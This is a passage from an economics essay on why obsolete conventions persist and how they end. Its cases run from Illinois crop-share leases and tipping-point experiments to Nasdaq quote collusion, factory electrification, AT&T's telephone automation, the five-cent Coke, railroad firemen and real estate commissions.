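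Some economists think such lock-in is rare in practice. Spulber's *Unlocking Technology* argues that it is unusual because consumers can coordinate with each other and firms have good reason to make their products work together when it is efficient. Pricing conventions can be made compatible too, as when clients convert a law firm's flat-fee proposal back into hours. But Spulber's argument applies best to a few large companies that can meet and agree on a standard, and less well to thousands of people who each deal with a few neighbors.

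### Why Illinois farmers split the crop in half

Under a crop-share lease, a tenant farms someone else's land and pays with a fraction of the harvest. *Competition and Custom in Economic Contracts* (Young and Burke, 2000) examined 935 such leases from a 1995 survey by the Illinois agricultural extension service. Landlord and tenant could have agreed on any fraction, and on different ones for corn, soybeans and wheat. Nearly all the leases used the same fraction for every crop, and more than 90% of the tenants received either half or two-thirds of the harvest.

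The fraction depended on where the farm was. In the north of the state, about 95% of leases split the crop equally. In the south, only 14% did, while 31% gave the tenant three-fifths and 54% gave two-thirds. This makes rough economic sense, because southern soil is poorer on average and a tenant needs a larger share of a smaller crop to make the same living. Within each region, though, the split barely varied with soil quality. The best farms in a county could be nearly twice as productive as the worst and have the same lease. Southern tenants also received a larger share than northern tenants on land of the same quality.

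Young and Burke explained the pattern with a model in which a landlord is more likely to offer a lease if it pays well, if it uses a simple fraction, and if the neighbors use it. They simulated an imaginary state with 200 farms on mixed soils, better on average in the north. When landlords ignored their neighbors, the tenant's share varied with the soil from farm to farm. With a moderate pull toward conformity, the north settled on 50% and the south on 60%, with a few pockets of other leases. With a stronger pull, the two regions kept their different customs and became more uniform internally. Regional customs last in the model because only the few farms along the border have neighbors with a different lease, and each region's share still roughly suits its average soil.

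The evidence also counts against two other explanations. Wages were lower in the south than in the north, so southern tenants did not need a bigger share to keep them from leaving for other jobs. Seed and fertilizer costs were divided nearly as uniformly as the crop, so landlords were not making up the difference through those costs.

The custom shifted substantial income to tenants on better land. Burke (2015), in *The Distributional Effects of Contractual Norms*, used records from more than 6,000 Illinois farms between 1980 and 1994 and found that a tenant's net income rose by $5.60 an acre for every ten points on the state's soil rating, or $2,800 a year on 500 acres. The rating ran from 45 to 100 on these farms, and the median tenant made about $37 an acre. Differences in farmers' skill may explain a little of the gap, since Burke could not follow the same farmer from one farm to another,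 but hardly all of it. Some economists have argued that better farmers get the better land and earn the extra. For that to explain the whole gap under an equal split, corn yields would have had to rise by at least 2 bushels an acre for each point of soil quality, and they rose by about 0.94.

Agronomists at the University of Illinois had worked out the soil rating by 1978, so a landlord and tenant in 1995 could have adjusted the split in their lease with a soil map and some arithmetic. Few seem to have done so. Burke sensibly suggests that a customary split spares two people who have to work together from haggling, and that a party who accepts it signals that they will be easy to deal with. (The usual 6% commission for American real estate agents is, in Burke's view, a custom that arose by accident.) If Burke is right about haggling and signaling, the equal split may not be obsolete. Neither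 study documents a regional custom giving way, so forecasters cannot learn from them what would end one.

### Tipping points in the laboratory

Experiments can also show a convention ending, because the experimenter can keep pushing until it does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and placed them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs within a group saw a picture of a face, and each person typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Nobody knew how big the group was or what the others were doing, but every group soon settled on one name.

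The researchers then added confederates who always used the same new name, whatever their partners did. In five groups the confederates made up less than 25% of the total, and all five kept the old name, with an average of only 6% of the ordinary participants using the new one at the end. In the other five groups the confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and most of the participants in each group adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, the group that switched had just one more confederate than the group that didn't.

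The threshold formula would put the tipping point in this game at 50%, since the new name was worth as much as the old one and cost nothing to adopt. Memory explains most of the difference between that prediction and the observed tipping point. The participants behaved as if they remembered roughly their last twelve partners and followed the majority among them. If a quarter of your partners use the new name, there is about a one-in-twenty chance that at least six of the last twelve did. A few people therefore switch by chance, which makes the new name more common and leads others to switch. In simulations of large groups, Centola and colleagues found that this process tips the group when the committed minority reaches about 24%.

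They warned against treating 25% as a universal figure. In their model, the threshold rises when people have longer memories but stays well below half. The result also depends on dissenters who never give in, and a company trying out a new way of charging is not that committed. People in the experiment had no attachment to the old name and had used it for only a few minutes.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2020) studied a case much closer to an obsolete convention, because the old way gradually became worse. The laboratory experiment put 1,020 students in 54 groups, most of 20 people. Randomly paired participants each chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue, so blue became the norm. In each later period, some people's rewards changed so that they earned more from green, until everybody did.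 Participants knew this would happen. Those who chose a different color from their partner were penalized, most heavily if they broke with the majority.

In this game, the tipping threshold is one half minus half the ratio of the benefit of changing to the maximum penalty. If the benefit is 40% of the penalty, the threshold is 30%. The researchers varied the threshold and tried several ways of helping a group to change.

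| Condition | Threshold | Groups that changed, out of six |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 |
| Larger benefit from changing | 30% | 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 |
| Participants set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 |
| Poll of what people prefer | 43% | 5 |
| Public information on preferences | 43% | 4 |
| Smaller group | 43% | 3 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 |
| Instant information on others' choices | 43% | 1 |

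Andreoni and colleagues' model, fitted to these results, puts the dividing line at a tipping point of about 35%. Groups with a lower tipping point usually changed without help, while those with a higher one usually stayed with a color that nobody wanted. The firms pricing by the hour had a tipping point of 37.5% even when the new method was three times as good, so they might well have kept hourly pricing, though a cutoff from one laboratory game isn't enough to establish that. The same model correctly predicted which of Centola and colleagues' groups would change.

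The poll worked better than almost anything else, although it didn't change anyone's rewards. This fits Farrell and Saloner's reasoning that people who know what the others want can move together. Instant information about others' behavior hardly helped. Groups that had it made fewer attempts to change than the baseline groups, probably because would-be leaders could see that everyone else was still choosing blue. Published figures on how many firms still use an old convention could discourage people in the same way. Most people who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout. These leaders tended to like risk and dislike conforming.

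When participants could set the penalties, they set them too high and raised them over time, especially after paying large ones. This suggests that a trade may not relax its own rules once they stop being useful.

The sessions lasted less than 75 minutes, and students played for about $36 each. A forecaster can use them to estimate what share of people has to switch, but not how many years it takes to reach that share.

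### The missing eighths

In the early 1990s, US stock prices moved in eighths of a dollar, a unit that the SEC Historical Society traces to Spanish dollars that people could cut into eight pieces. On Nasdaq, competing dealers called market makers each quoted a price at which they would buy a stock and a higher price at which they would sell it. The gap between the best buying and selling prices, called the spread, was the investor's cost of trading.

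Christie and Schultz (1994), in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?*, found that for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq stocks, dealers almost never quoted a price ending in one, three, five or seven eighths. If every quote is an even eighth, the spread is at least a quarter of a dollar. Each dealer had reason to keep this minimum as long as the others did.

Newspapers reported the finding on May 26 and 27, 1994. *Why Did NASDAQ Market Makers Stop Avoiding Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994), by Christie, Schultz and Jeffrey Harris, describes what followed. On May 27, dealers in Amgen, Cisco and Microsoft began to quote odd eighths in large numbers, and spreads in those stocks fell by nearly half. Apple followed on the next trading day. Virtually all the dealers in Apple and Microsoft, the two stocks for which the researchers had each dealer's quotes, changed together. Dealers had avoided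 odd eighths for at least three years.

Benston (2007), in *Did NASDAQ market makers successfully collude to increase spreads?*, pointed out that the sudden collapse of the convention of avoiding odd-eighth quotes showed up in four of the five most heavily traded of the 70 stocks, and that several other researchers had failed to find it in the rest. Benston, who had reviewed the original papers for the dealers' association that ran Nasdaq, doubted that the dealers had widened spreads at all. *Why Nasdaq market makers avoid odd-eighth quotes* offered an innocent explanation, in which brokers send their orders to a favored dealer regardless of who has the best price. That might explain a stable pattern across many stocks, but it is hard to see how it could explain why Microsoft's dealers changed their habits the day after a newspaper story.

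Other evidence suggests that the dealers were watching one another. Federal investigators obtained recordings of traders scolding colleagues at other firms for "breaking the spread", and dealers later settled a class action for $925 million. Simaan, Weaver and Whitcomb (2003), in *Market Maker Quotation Behavior and Pretrade Transparency*, found that dealers were more willing to use the avoided price points when they could post quotes anonymously on electronic networks. The case differs from the coordination game in that a dealer who broke the convention could win business and was deterred by the prospect of an angry phone call, whereas a firm that changes its pricing method alone loses.

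The formula still helps explain the speed. Publicity made the old practice legally dangerous for every dealer on the same day, and every dealer knew that the others had read the same news. In the formula, a became negative. If a = −3, b = 6 and c = 2, the tipping point is below zero, so each dealer does better by changing even if nobody else does. Such a shock can end a convention in a day even when years of steady improvement in the alternative could not.

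Tipping can happen in either direction. *The initiation and withdrawal of odd-eighth quotes among Nasdaq stocks* (Christie and Schultz, 1999) covers 67 stocks in which dealers began quoting in odd eighths and 58 in which they stopped. Many of the changes were complete within a day.

The case doesn't belong in a reference class of persistence times, because no technology had made the practice obsolete, but it is a useful example of how this type of convention ends.

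### Recognizing the type and its lag

The most direct way to test whether mutual expectation holds a convention in place is to ask people whether they would switch if everyone they deal with switched tomorrow. If they say yes but would not go first, the convention persists mainly because of mutual expectation. If they say no, because the change would disrupt their own operations or cut their income, something else is keeping the convention in place, and wider use of the alternative will do little to weaken it.

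A forecaster can also look for some signs without asking anyone. One is that people in different circumstances follow the same custom, especially if a different custom begins across a boundary, as with the Illinois leases. Another is that people use the alternative where no one can see them, as the Nasdaq dealers did, or inside their own firm but not with outsiders. New firms that deal mainly with each other may adopt the alternative while new firms that sell to established ones do not.

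Such a convention usually stays in place for a long time and then changes quickly. Its stability is poor evidence that people are content with it, and low use of the alternative is poor evidence that it will last much longer. In Andreoni and colleagues' experimental groups, nearly everyone could prefer green while nearly everyone chose blue. Surveys of what people would like to do are therefore more useful here than for other conventions, where invoices and contracts are a better guide.

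Because the change is quick, the choice of end point matters less than usual. In Microsoft's stock, the old practice lost its majority and nearly disappeared on the same day. Across a whole country the decline may still look gradual, because regions and trades tip at different times and the national average smooths out the jumps. A forecaster who has only national figures could mistake a series of sudden local changes for slow persuasion.

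Forecasts for these conventions should separate ordinary years from years with a public shock, such as a new law, a scandal or an announcement by a very large buyer, because a constant hazard rate fits them badly. Suppose a convention has a 2% chance of ending in an ordinary year and a 40% chance in a year with a shock, and that one year in ten brings a shock. The average hazard is then 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 40% = 5.8% a year, which gives a median remaining life of between eleven and twelve years. More than two-thirds of that risk comes from the shock years, so forecasters should spend most of their effort on what could cause a shock and how soon. If a shock comes and the convention survives it, the 40% estimate was probably too high.

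## Conventions built into how an organization works

Companies keep obsolete arrangements for decades, even though a manager can order everyone to change on the same day, without anyone having to go first. Equipment, prices, records and jobs have often been shaped around the old way of doing one task, so a manager who changes that task has to change much of the rest too. American factories took about forty years to reorganize around electric motors. AT&T, which ran most American telephones, took nearly sixty years to automate local calls.

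### From one engine to a motor for each machine

Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983) describes how factories ran before electricity. One steam engine or water wheel turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, hung from the ceiling along the length of each floor. Belts carried the power from these line shafts to shorter shafts and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafting turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one break could stop a whole room. A large plant had thousands of feet of shafting and thousands of oil drippers, which the machine operators had to fill every day.

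Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, the year after Edison began selling power. At first, most just replaced the engine with a motor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, in 1895, one motor in the basement turned the shafts for 1,200 looms. The swap was easy because everything past the engine stayed the same, but that also meant the factory kept most of its old problems.

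Under the next arrangement, group drive, a factory sorted its machines into groups and gave each group a motor and a short line shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors turning about a mile of shafting in perhaps 40 shops. Managers could stop one department without stopping the others and run the shafts in any direction, so new factories had wings that a central engine would have had trouble reaching. Before 1900, a few manufacturers adopted unit drive, which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts.

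| Year | Electric motors' share of the power capacity driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | just under 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | about 78% |

These shares include motors that turned line shafts, so they measure how much factories used electricity, not how many had abandoned line shafts. Nobody collected figures on how factories distributed power, so Devine infers from engineers' debates, machine tool design and the growth of electric utilities that unit drive became the most common method only in the 1920s. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still thought group drive was better for many jobs, and a Maine shoe factory ran on an electrically driven line shaft until 1962.

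Unit drive looked unimpressive to anyone who compared only power costs. It needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Fuel or purchased electricity made up only about 0.5 to 3% of production costs, so even a large saving on power barely lowered the total. The main benefits came from removing the shafts, which allowed a factory to arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead, let in daylight and add a wing without rehanging shafts. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarized manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 to 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Enthusiasts probably supplied most of those reports, but even half that gain would have been worth far more than the cost of fuel.

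To get these benefits, a factory owner needed a different building, layout and machines. In 1901 toolmakers were still building most machines to run from belts, and by 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for unit drive. Owners also needed a supply of power. In 1909 factories generated 64% of the electricity for their own motors, but by 1919 they were buying 57% of it from utilities. Buying power made electricity available to small firms that could not afford a generating plant.

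### The productivity gains of the 1920s

Paul David used the slow electrification of factories to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. David, quoted in the newsletter post *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*, pointed out that an observer in 1900 was living about as long after Edison's lamp and first power stations as people in 1990 were after the first microprocessor. Electric motors did not supply half of factory power until around 1920.

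David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, found that American manufacturing output grew less than 1% a year faster than the labor and capital that went into it for about three decades before 1919, then more than 5% a year faster between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a common cause rather than a run of separate inventions. Output per unit of capital also rose more in industries that had electrified more.

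The timing suggests that reorganization mattered more than electricity itself. Electric motors' share of factory power rose from about a quarter to more than half between 1909 and 1919. By Devine's figures, output per hour of work rose only 12% in that decade, then 72% in the next, when unit drive took over.

But electrification was not the only cause of the productivity surge. David and Wright note that industrial wages, relative to other prices, were 50 to 70% higher after 1920 than ten years earlier. War and then legislation had cut off mass immigration from Europe, and employers responded by hiring more carefully and keeping workers longer. David and Wright argue that electrification and these changes in employment reinforced each other, so it is hard to say how much of the surge either would have produced alone.

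### Replacing the switchboard

In 1889 Almon Strowger invented a switch that could connect telephone calls without an operator. AT&T did not automate its last local exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, until 1978. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) asked why full automation took almost ninety years.

AT&T faced few of the usual obstacles to adopting automatic telephone switches. It had plenty of capital, owned the regional operating companies, and made its equipment through its subsidiary Western Electric. It tested automatic switches in the early 1900s and found that they neither saved much money nor gave better service than operators. By about 1917 the machines could match operators for speed and accuracy, and AT&T began to recommend them for large cities, where its engineers expected them to reduce the need for operators by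 70 to 80%. The first AT&T dial telephones went into service in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. Dial telephones made up 32% of the company's total by 1930 and 60% by 1940.

Operators did much more than plug in wires. They took the caller's request, timed the call, wrote the billing ticket, looked up numbers and helped in emergencies. Removing them therefore affected nearly every part of the business:

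- **Prices.** Operators' wages were the main cost that varied with the number of calls. Automatic switches turned much of that cost into capital spending, which changed the company's accounts, and AT&T needed regulators' approval to change its rates.
- **Billing.** Other workers had to take over timing calls and writing tickets.
- **Plant.** Each exchange needed new equipment and wiring, and sometimes a new building. Engineers also had to design switchboards that could connect automatic exchanges with manual ones.
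- **Staffing.** Exchanges hired temporary operators for the months before the change, and then mechanics to maintain the machines.

Customers had to learn to dial, and some resented having to do the operator's job. They also needed new handsets, directories and numbers. A big-city telephone number consisted of the name of an exchange and four digits, and a caller could not dial a name. AT&T printed letters beside the digits on the dial so that callers could dial the first three letters of the exchange's name. Feigenbaum and Gross think dial service might not have been possible without the letters.

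Feigenbaum and Gross looked for these changes in the workforce by searching more than 26,000 newspaper pages for the dates when towns changed to dial and matching them with census records from 1910 to 1940. Their main comparison covers cities of up to 100,000 people, 261 of which had changed by 1940. After the change, the number of local operators fell by between a third and a half. The number of clerks rose by about 10%, electrical engineers by about 14% and managers by about 9%, while electricians fell by about 10%. Some of the shift from electricians to engineers could be a change in job titles. The results show that automating one task rearranged the work around it, but not that this rearrangement caused the delay. The evidence for that comes from company records, which describe decades of adjustments.

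### Why automating one task can raise costs

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show how a firm can lose money by automating its most important task. The firm has several activities, such as billing and long-distance service. Each activity needs a task of its own plus one task that all the activities share, which at AT&T was switching calls. People or machines can do any of these tasks. Automating a task saves α/2, and an activity costs β less when people do both of its tasks or machines do both:

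cost of an activity = 1 − (α/2 × number of its two tasks automated) − (β if both tasks use the same method)

Suppose α = 0.3 and β = 0.2. If people do everything, each activity costs 0.80. If the firm automates only the shared task, the cost rises to 0.85, because the machine saves 0.15 but its poor fit with the remaining manual work adds 0.20. If the firm automates everything, the cost falls to 0.50. Whenever β is greater than α/2, automating only the shared task raises running costs, so it would be a mistake even if the machine were free.

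A complete change has to pay for itself. A firm with ten activities has to automate eleven tasks. If the costs above are in dollars, full automation saves $3 on each unit of output. At $30,000 a year for each automated task, the firm needs to sell 110,000 units a year to break even. (The full model also makes costs rise with the number of activities, and lets the firm change its price, but the comparison works the same way.)

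A pilot project can fail even though the complete change would succeed, so forecasters should not infer much from a failed pilot unless they know whether the surrounding work changed too. AT&T's early pilots are a weak example of this because the company had good reason to think the switches themselves were not ready.

### Large cities first

The need to reorganize the business may explain why AT&T waited until 1919 to start automating its telephone switching, but by then it knew most of what had to change. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the pace of automation over the next six decades mainly to the size of local markets.

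A telephone exchange with Q subscribers has Q(Q − 1)/2 possible connections, or about Q²/2. An exchange with 1,000 subscribers has about half a million and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Feigenbaum and Gross assume that the cost of manual service grows in proportion to possible connections. If automatic switching cuts the cost per connection from c to c′, the saving is

(c − c′) × Q²/2

so an exchange ten times as large saves a hundred times as much. Even steady improvements in the technology would take a long time to make it pay in small towns, and in 1940 more than 43% of Americans lived in rural areas.

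Larger cities generally got dial service first, which fits this explanation. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the data had at least some dial service, compared with 79% of the next 50, 31% of cities ranked 101 to 500, and 7% of the rest. Santa Catalina Island had about 2,000 residents when it finally got dial service. Cities where more young women had jobs did not change sooner, so a general shortage of workers was probably not the reason.

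The squared term probably overstates the effect of size, because operators connect only the calls that people make. The industry employed 15.5 people per million calls in 1902 and 12.7 in 1922, even though there were six times as many telephones by then and few had dials. Manual service needed less labor per call as the whole network grew, although it may still have been getting harder in the largest cities.

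Some of the first companies to buy Strowger's automatic switch were small rural independents that could not afford to have an operator on duty day and night. The switch let them offer service at hours when they would otherwise have had none. They may also have had less to rearrange than AT&T, which had spent decades building a national system around operators.

### Technologies that needed little else to change

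Some technologies spread quickly because they fit into existing work. Farmers who planted hybrid corn, a higher-yielding cross between different strains, did not have to change much about how they farmed. Feigenbaum and Gross note that antibiotics also spread rapidly in the mid-twentieth century without much change in medical practice. Steam engines replaced many water wheels without a redesign of the factory because they could turn the same shafts.

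In *Power and Prediction*, a 2022 book about AI in business, the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb call a technology that improves one procedure without changing the others a *point solution*. A *system solution* works only if other procedures also change. Gaskell's summary of the book, *To Gain From AI, We Need Systems Change*, also describes its third category, the *application solution*, which is a new procedure that needs no changes elsewhere. Software that flags suspicious card payments is a point solution. An online shop that predicts what customers want and ships it before they order needs a system solution because it has to handle many returns.

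*AI Adoption and System-Wide Change* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2021) models a retailer that decides what to recommend to each customer and what to keep in stock. Without AI, the retailer recommends its bestseller to everyone and stocks plenty of it. With AI, it can predict what each customer wants and vary its recommendations, but it may not have the right items in stock.

Suppose the bestseller is the right product for half the customers. In a loosely linked business, a good recommendation is worth 2 and having the recommended item in stock is worth 1, each regardless of the other. In a tightly linked business, the retailer earns 4 if both are right and nothing otherwise. The model then gives these average returns per customer:

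| | Loosely linked | Tightly linked |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2 | 2 |
| AI recommendations, same stock as before | 2.5 | 2 |
| AI recommendations, stockroom informed | 3 | 4 |

In the model, AI alone helps only the loosely linked business. Once the two departments communicate, the tightly linked business gains twice as much as the loosely linked one. A slow start in a tightly linked organization is therefore poor evidence that the eventual gain will be small. The model leaves out what it takes to get departments to communicate, which in practice may be most of the problem.

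Adapting an organization to a new technology can raise its costs for years. *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies*, by Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, reviews studies of "co-invention", the new processes organizations must devise before a technology pays off. Hospitals that adopted electronic medical records in cities with many health-technology workers eventually reduced their costs. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption, with little benefit. Economists call a similar pattern of losses before gains the productivity J-curve.

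### Convention or ordinary cost

A skeptic could explain most of these delays without interdependence. In the early 1890s, steam cost large factories less than electricity. The price of purchased power fell sharply only after about 1914, and David and Wright accept that replacing a factory that still worked was often unprofitable before the 1920s. Small towns had too few calls to justify automatic switches. Even hybrid corn reached some states much later than others. Griliches (1957), in *Hybrid Corn*, fitted logistic curves to the crop's spread and traced the late starts to profitability, since seed companies first developed and sold suitable varieties where the market was dense and costs were low.

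The objection is right about many of the years in these delays. At AT&T, manual switching was not obsolete until around 1917 at the earliest, when automatic switches became economical in large cities. Dial passed half of the company's telephones in the 1930s, probably in the second half. Manual switching therefore persisted for about twenty years after it became obsolete, including the Depression, when AT&T planned few conversions. For small towns, the starting date should be later. For factories, a reasonable starting date is between 1904, when most engineers expected unit drive to prevail for large machines, and 1917, when cheap power from utilities was becoming widely available. Unit drive became the most common method in the 1920s, so the lag was probably between five and twenty-five years. These lags are much shorter than the forty and ninety years that people usually quote.

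Interdependence is one reason switching is expensive, so the two explanations overlap, but a forecaster needs to know which costs are delaying the change. Buildings and machines wear out on a fairly predictable schedule. Devine found that utilities sold power more easily to firms building new plants than to firms that already generated their own, so the age of existing equipment is worth checking. The cost of working out a new system falls with experience, often faster than equipment wears out. AT&T eventually had a standard procedure for converting an exchange, and later conversions benefited from the mistakes of earlier ones.

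AT&T may also be an unusual case because it was a regulated monopoly. Regulators limited its return on capital, which could have weakened its incentive to cut costs. Feigenbaum and Gross reply that the rules encouraged AT&T to buy equipment, which it could use to justify higher rates, and that a monopoly could spread the cost over more customers. They add that Britain took from 1912 to 1976 to automate its exchanges and Australia from 1912 to 1991. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how competition would have affected the pace. Competing companies might have moved faster to win customers, or more slowly because each would have been smaller.

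### Scoring interdependence

A forecaster can estimate interdependence by counting the contracts, systems, job descriptions and measures that assume the old task. Each item scores one point if somebody would have to change it before the organization could do the task the new way. An item that would only become a little less convenient scores nothing. Telephone switching in 1919 would have scored about 15:

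| Type | What assumed an operator | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Rates that regulators had approved | 1 |
| Systems | Switchboards and wiring, buildings, handsets, numbers, directories, billing tickets, information and emergency services, connections to manual exchanges | 8 |
| Job descriptions | Operators, supervisors, clerks, maintenance staff | 4 |
| Measures | Timing of calls, cost accounts | 2 |

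Hybrid corn would have scored close to zero. Electric motors would have scored one or two if they only replaced the steam engine, and much more if each machine got its own motor. The score depends on how an organization plans to use a technology, so a forecaster should score the use that would end the convention.

The count should come from people who do the neighboring jobs, because the manager of the task will miss things. It will probably still be too low at first, since some problems appear only when people try to make the change. Someone listing what dial service required might have overlooked the exchange names. It also helps to mark the items that need agreement from outsiders, such as regulators or customers, because a manager cannot order them to accept a change. At AT&T these items included the rates and, in practice, customers' dialing.

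The score ranks conventions but does not convert into years. Reprinting a directory counts for one point, and so does winning a rate case, which is far harder. Nobody has scored enough past cases to say how much time a point adds. Two people should score each convention separately before checking how long it has lasted, because knowing that it lasted a long time could lead them to find more connections.

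It is most useful to compare an established organization with a new one. A company that starts today has no old forms, job descriptions or reports to change, so its score is lower, sometimes zero. If the gap is large and new companies can enter the market easily, the convention will probably decline as they gain market share, before established companies give it up. If entry is difficult, the forecaster can repeat the established company's count every year. A company whose score has fallen from fifteen to six may still do the task entirely the old way, but it has much less left to change.

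## Conventions protected by contracts, incomes and rules

Firemen on steam locomotives shoveled coal and tended the fire. American railroads finished replacing steam with diesel around 1959, yet in 1985 they still employed about 5,000 firemen. Railroad managers had been trying to end the job since 1956, but they needed the consent of the firemen's union. They knew how to run a train without a fireman, and no railroad was waiting for another to go first.

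When contracts, incomes or rules protect a convention, forecasting how long it will last depends less on understanding the technology than on knowing who has to agree to a change.

### The five-cent Coke

Coca-Cola went on sale in Atlanta in 1886 at five cents a glass. A 6.5-ounce serving still cost a nickel in most of the country in 1950, and the last nickel Cokes disappeared in 1959. Levy and Young, in *The Real Thing*, trace the early years of this fixed price to a contract. In 1899 the company guaranteed its bottlers syrup at $0.92 a gallon in perpetuity, so it could earn more from bottled Coke only by selling more syrup.

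Suppose a gallon cost 62 cents to make, which left the company 30 cents of profit. If bottlers used 1,000 gallons when a bottle sold for a nickel and 900 when it sold for six cents, the higher price would reduce the company's profit by $30, while the bottlers and shops would keep the extra penny on each bottle. The company had no legal power over shop prices, so it advertised the five-cent price. It printed "5¢" in almost every ad and on many of the millions of signs, trays and calendars it gave away, which made it awkward for a shopkeeper to charge six cents.

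In 1920 sugar was so expensive that the company was losing $29,000 a day. It tried to end the contract, and the bottlers sued. A new contract in 1921 replaced the perpetual price after 22 years, setting syrup at $1.17 a gallon plus six cents for every cent that sugar rose above seven cents a pound.

The company could now pass on its costs, but the nickel price lasted decades longer. The next coin up was a dime, and charging one would have doubled the price. The vending machines the company introduced in 1936 took only nickels, and machines that could make change did not arrive until 1946. In 1953 Robert Woodruff, who had led the company since 1923, asked the Treasury to mint a 7.5-cent coin.

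Customers were another obstacle. Young and Levy argue in *Explicit Evidence of an Implicit Contract* that the company treated the price as an unwritten promise and feared a backlash for breaking it. In 1947 a bottler in Alexandria, Louisiana, raised the price of a 24-bottle case from 80 cents to a dollar. A shop that sold Coke for a nickel took in $1.20 a case, so its margin fell from 40 cents to 20. About 40% of the shops tried to charge more. Their customers threatened to go elsewhere, pointing to the ad on the back of that week's *Life* magazine, and the bottler gave up after two months.

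Post-war inflation eventually put bottlers everywhere in the same position. By 1950, 125 of about 1,100 had raised their prices to shops, and in 1951 about a third had. The company then took "5¢" out of its advertising. By 1955 a bottle cost six, seven or ten cents, depending on the area.

A nickel was a workable price for most of the seventy-odd years often quoted as the lag. Sugar fell to three cents a pound in 1921, and the company's syrup sales more than doubled between 1928 and 1939. The price probably stopped making sense in the mid-1940s, when sugar cost four times what it had before the war and machines that made change were becoming available. If most bottlers had abandoned the nickel by 1955, the lag was about ten years or less. Levy and Young might date its start earlier, since they also find it puzzling that the price stayed the same through the shocks of previous decades.

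### Firemen without a fire

Some railroads ran electric locomotives without firemen as early as 1910, and diesel yard engines without them in the 1920s. In 1933 the Brotherhood of Locomotive Firemen and Enginemen began negotiating agreements that kept firemen on diesels, according to the federal appeals court decision *Brotherhood of Railroad Trainmen v. Akron & BBR Co* (D.C. Cir. 1967). The National Diesel Agreement of February 1937 extended the practice to most railroads and nearly all diesels.

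The concession cost the railroads almost nothing when they made it. *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 208* (1985), written by a panel that President Reagan appointed, repeats the railroads' account of the bargaining. In 1937 the large railroads had 218 diesels and 43,624 steam locomotives, and six of the nine railroads on the negotiating committee owned no diesels at all. The railroads had an interest in making the agreement look like an oversight, but they probably did give little thought to a rule about machines that most of them didn't own.

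In 1956 the railroads proposed to drop the rule requiring firemen in freight and yard service, then withdrew the proposal in return for a three-year truce. They tried again in 1959. After more than 13 months of study, a presidential commission concluded in February 1962 that the railroads should stop hiring firemen for those services. The unions rejected its report. After a strike threat in 1963, Congress sent the dispute to a panel called Arbitration Board 282. Time described this as the first peacetime arbitration Congress had ever imposed.

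The board issued its award on November 26, 1963. It let the railroads eliminate most of the jobs, although the union could choose 10% of freight and yard crews to keep a fireman. Firemen with two years' service or less received severance pay and left. Those with two to ten years could stay until the railroad offered them a comparable job, with guaranteed earnings for five years. Those with more than ten years kept their rights to work as firemen. By the time the award expired in March 1966, the railroads had eliminated about 18,000 jobs, roughly 60% of those it covered.

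Congress had limited the award to two years. When it expired, the union said the old rule was back in force, and the railroads disagreed. The courts decided that the railroads could not cut any more jobs under the award but did not have to restore the ones they had cut. The number of firemen therefore fell much more slowly after 1966. In 1970 the union was still asking for a large part of the 18,000 jobs back. The railroads estimated that restoring them all would add $233 million a year to the $179 million they were already spending on firemen, according to the *Report to the President by Emergency Board No. 177* (1970). The total would have been about two-thirds of the industry's net operating income.

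A July 1972 agreement turned the fireman's job largely into training for engineers and did not require a fireman on any particular freight or yard run. In June 1985 the railroads and the United Transportation Union, which had absorbed the firemen's brotherhood in 1969, agreed to send the remaining question to arbitration. Each craft in the union had a veto, and the firemen's committees rejected the deal by 46 to 43, although conductors, brakemen, switchmen, engineers, yardmasters and dining car stewards approved it. Emergency Board 208 then recommended eliminating the craft by attrition, with the railroads no longer replacing firemen who left. About 5,000 firemen remained, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House Panel Finds Railroad Firemen’s Jobs*.

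Arbitration Board 282 found that the firemen performed useful services, and it dismissed the charge that the railroads paid them to do no work. The union said that they kept watch, made running repairs and formed the pool from which engineers came. The board argued that in road freight service a brakeman usually rode in the cab too and could do what was necessary. By the checklist for obsolescence, the job still had functions, but someone already on the train could perform nearly all of them.

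The railroads finished replacing steam in 1959. Measured from then, it took about seven years for more than half of firemen's freight and yard jobs to disappear, and at least 26 years for the last fireman to go. The lag should be measured from an earlier date on lines that switched to diesel early.

### The real estate agent's percentage

American home sellers have usually paid 5 or 6% of the sale price in commission, which their agent shares with the buyer's agent. Buyers used to find out what was for sale mainly through their agent. Since the 2000s, they have been able to search most listings online, but the percentage has barely moved. Agents still show houses, negotiate and handle paperwork, and they usually earn nothing if the sale falls through, so the case for calling the convention obsolete is weaker than it is for the firemen. It's strongest for expensive homes, since an $800,000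 house is rarely twice as much work to sell as a $400,000 one.

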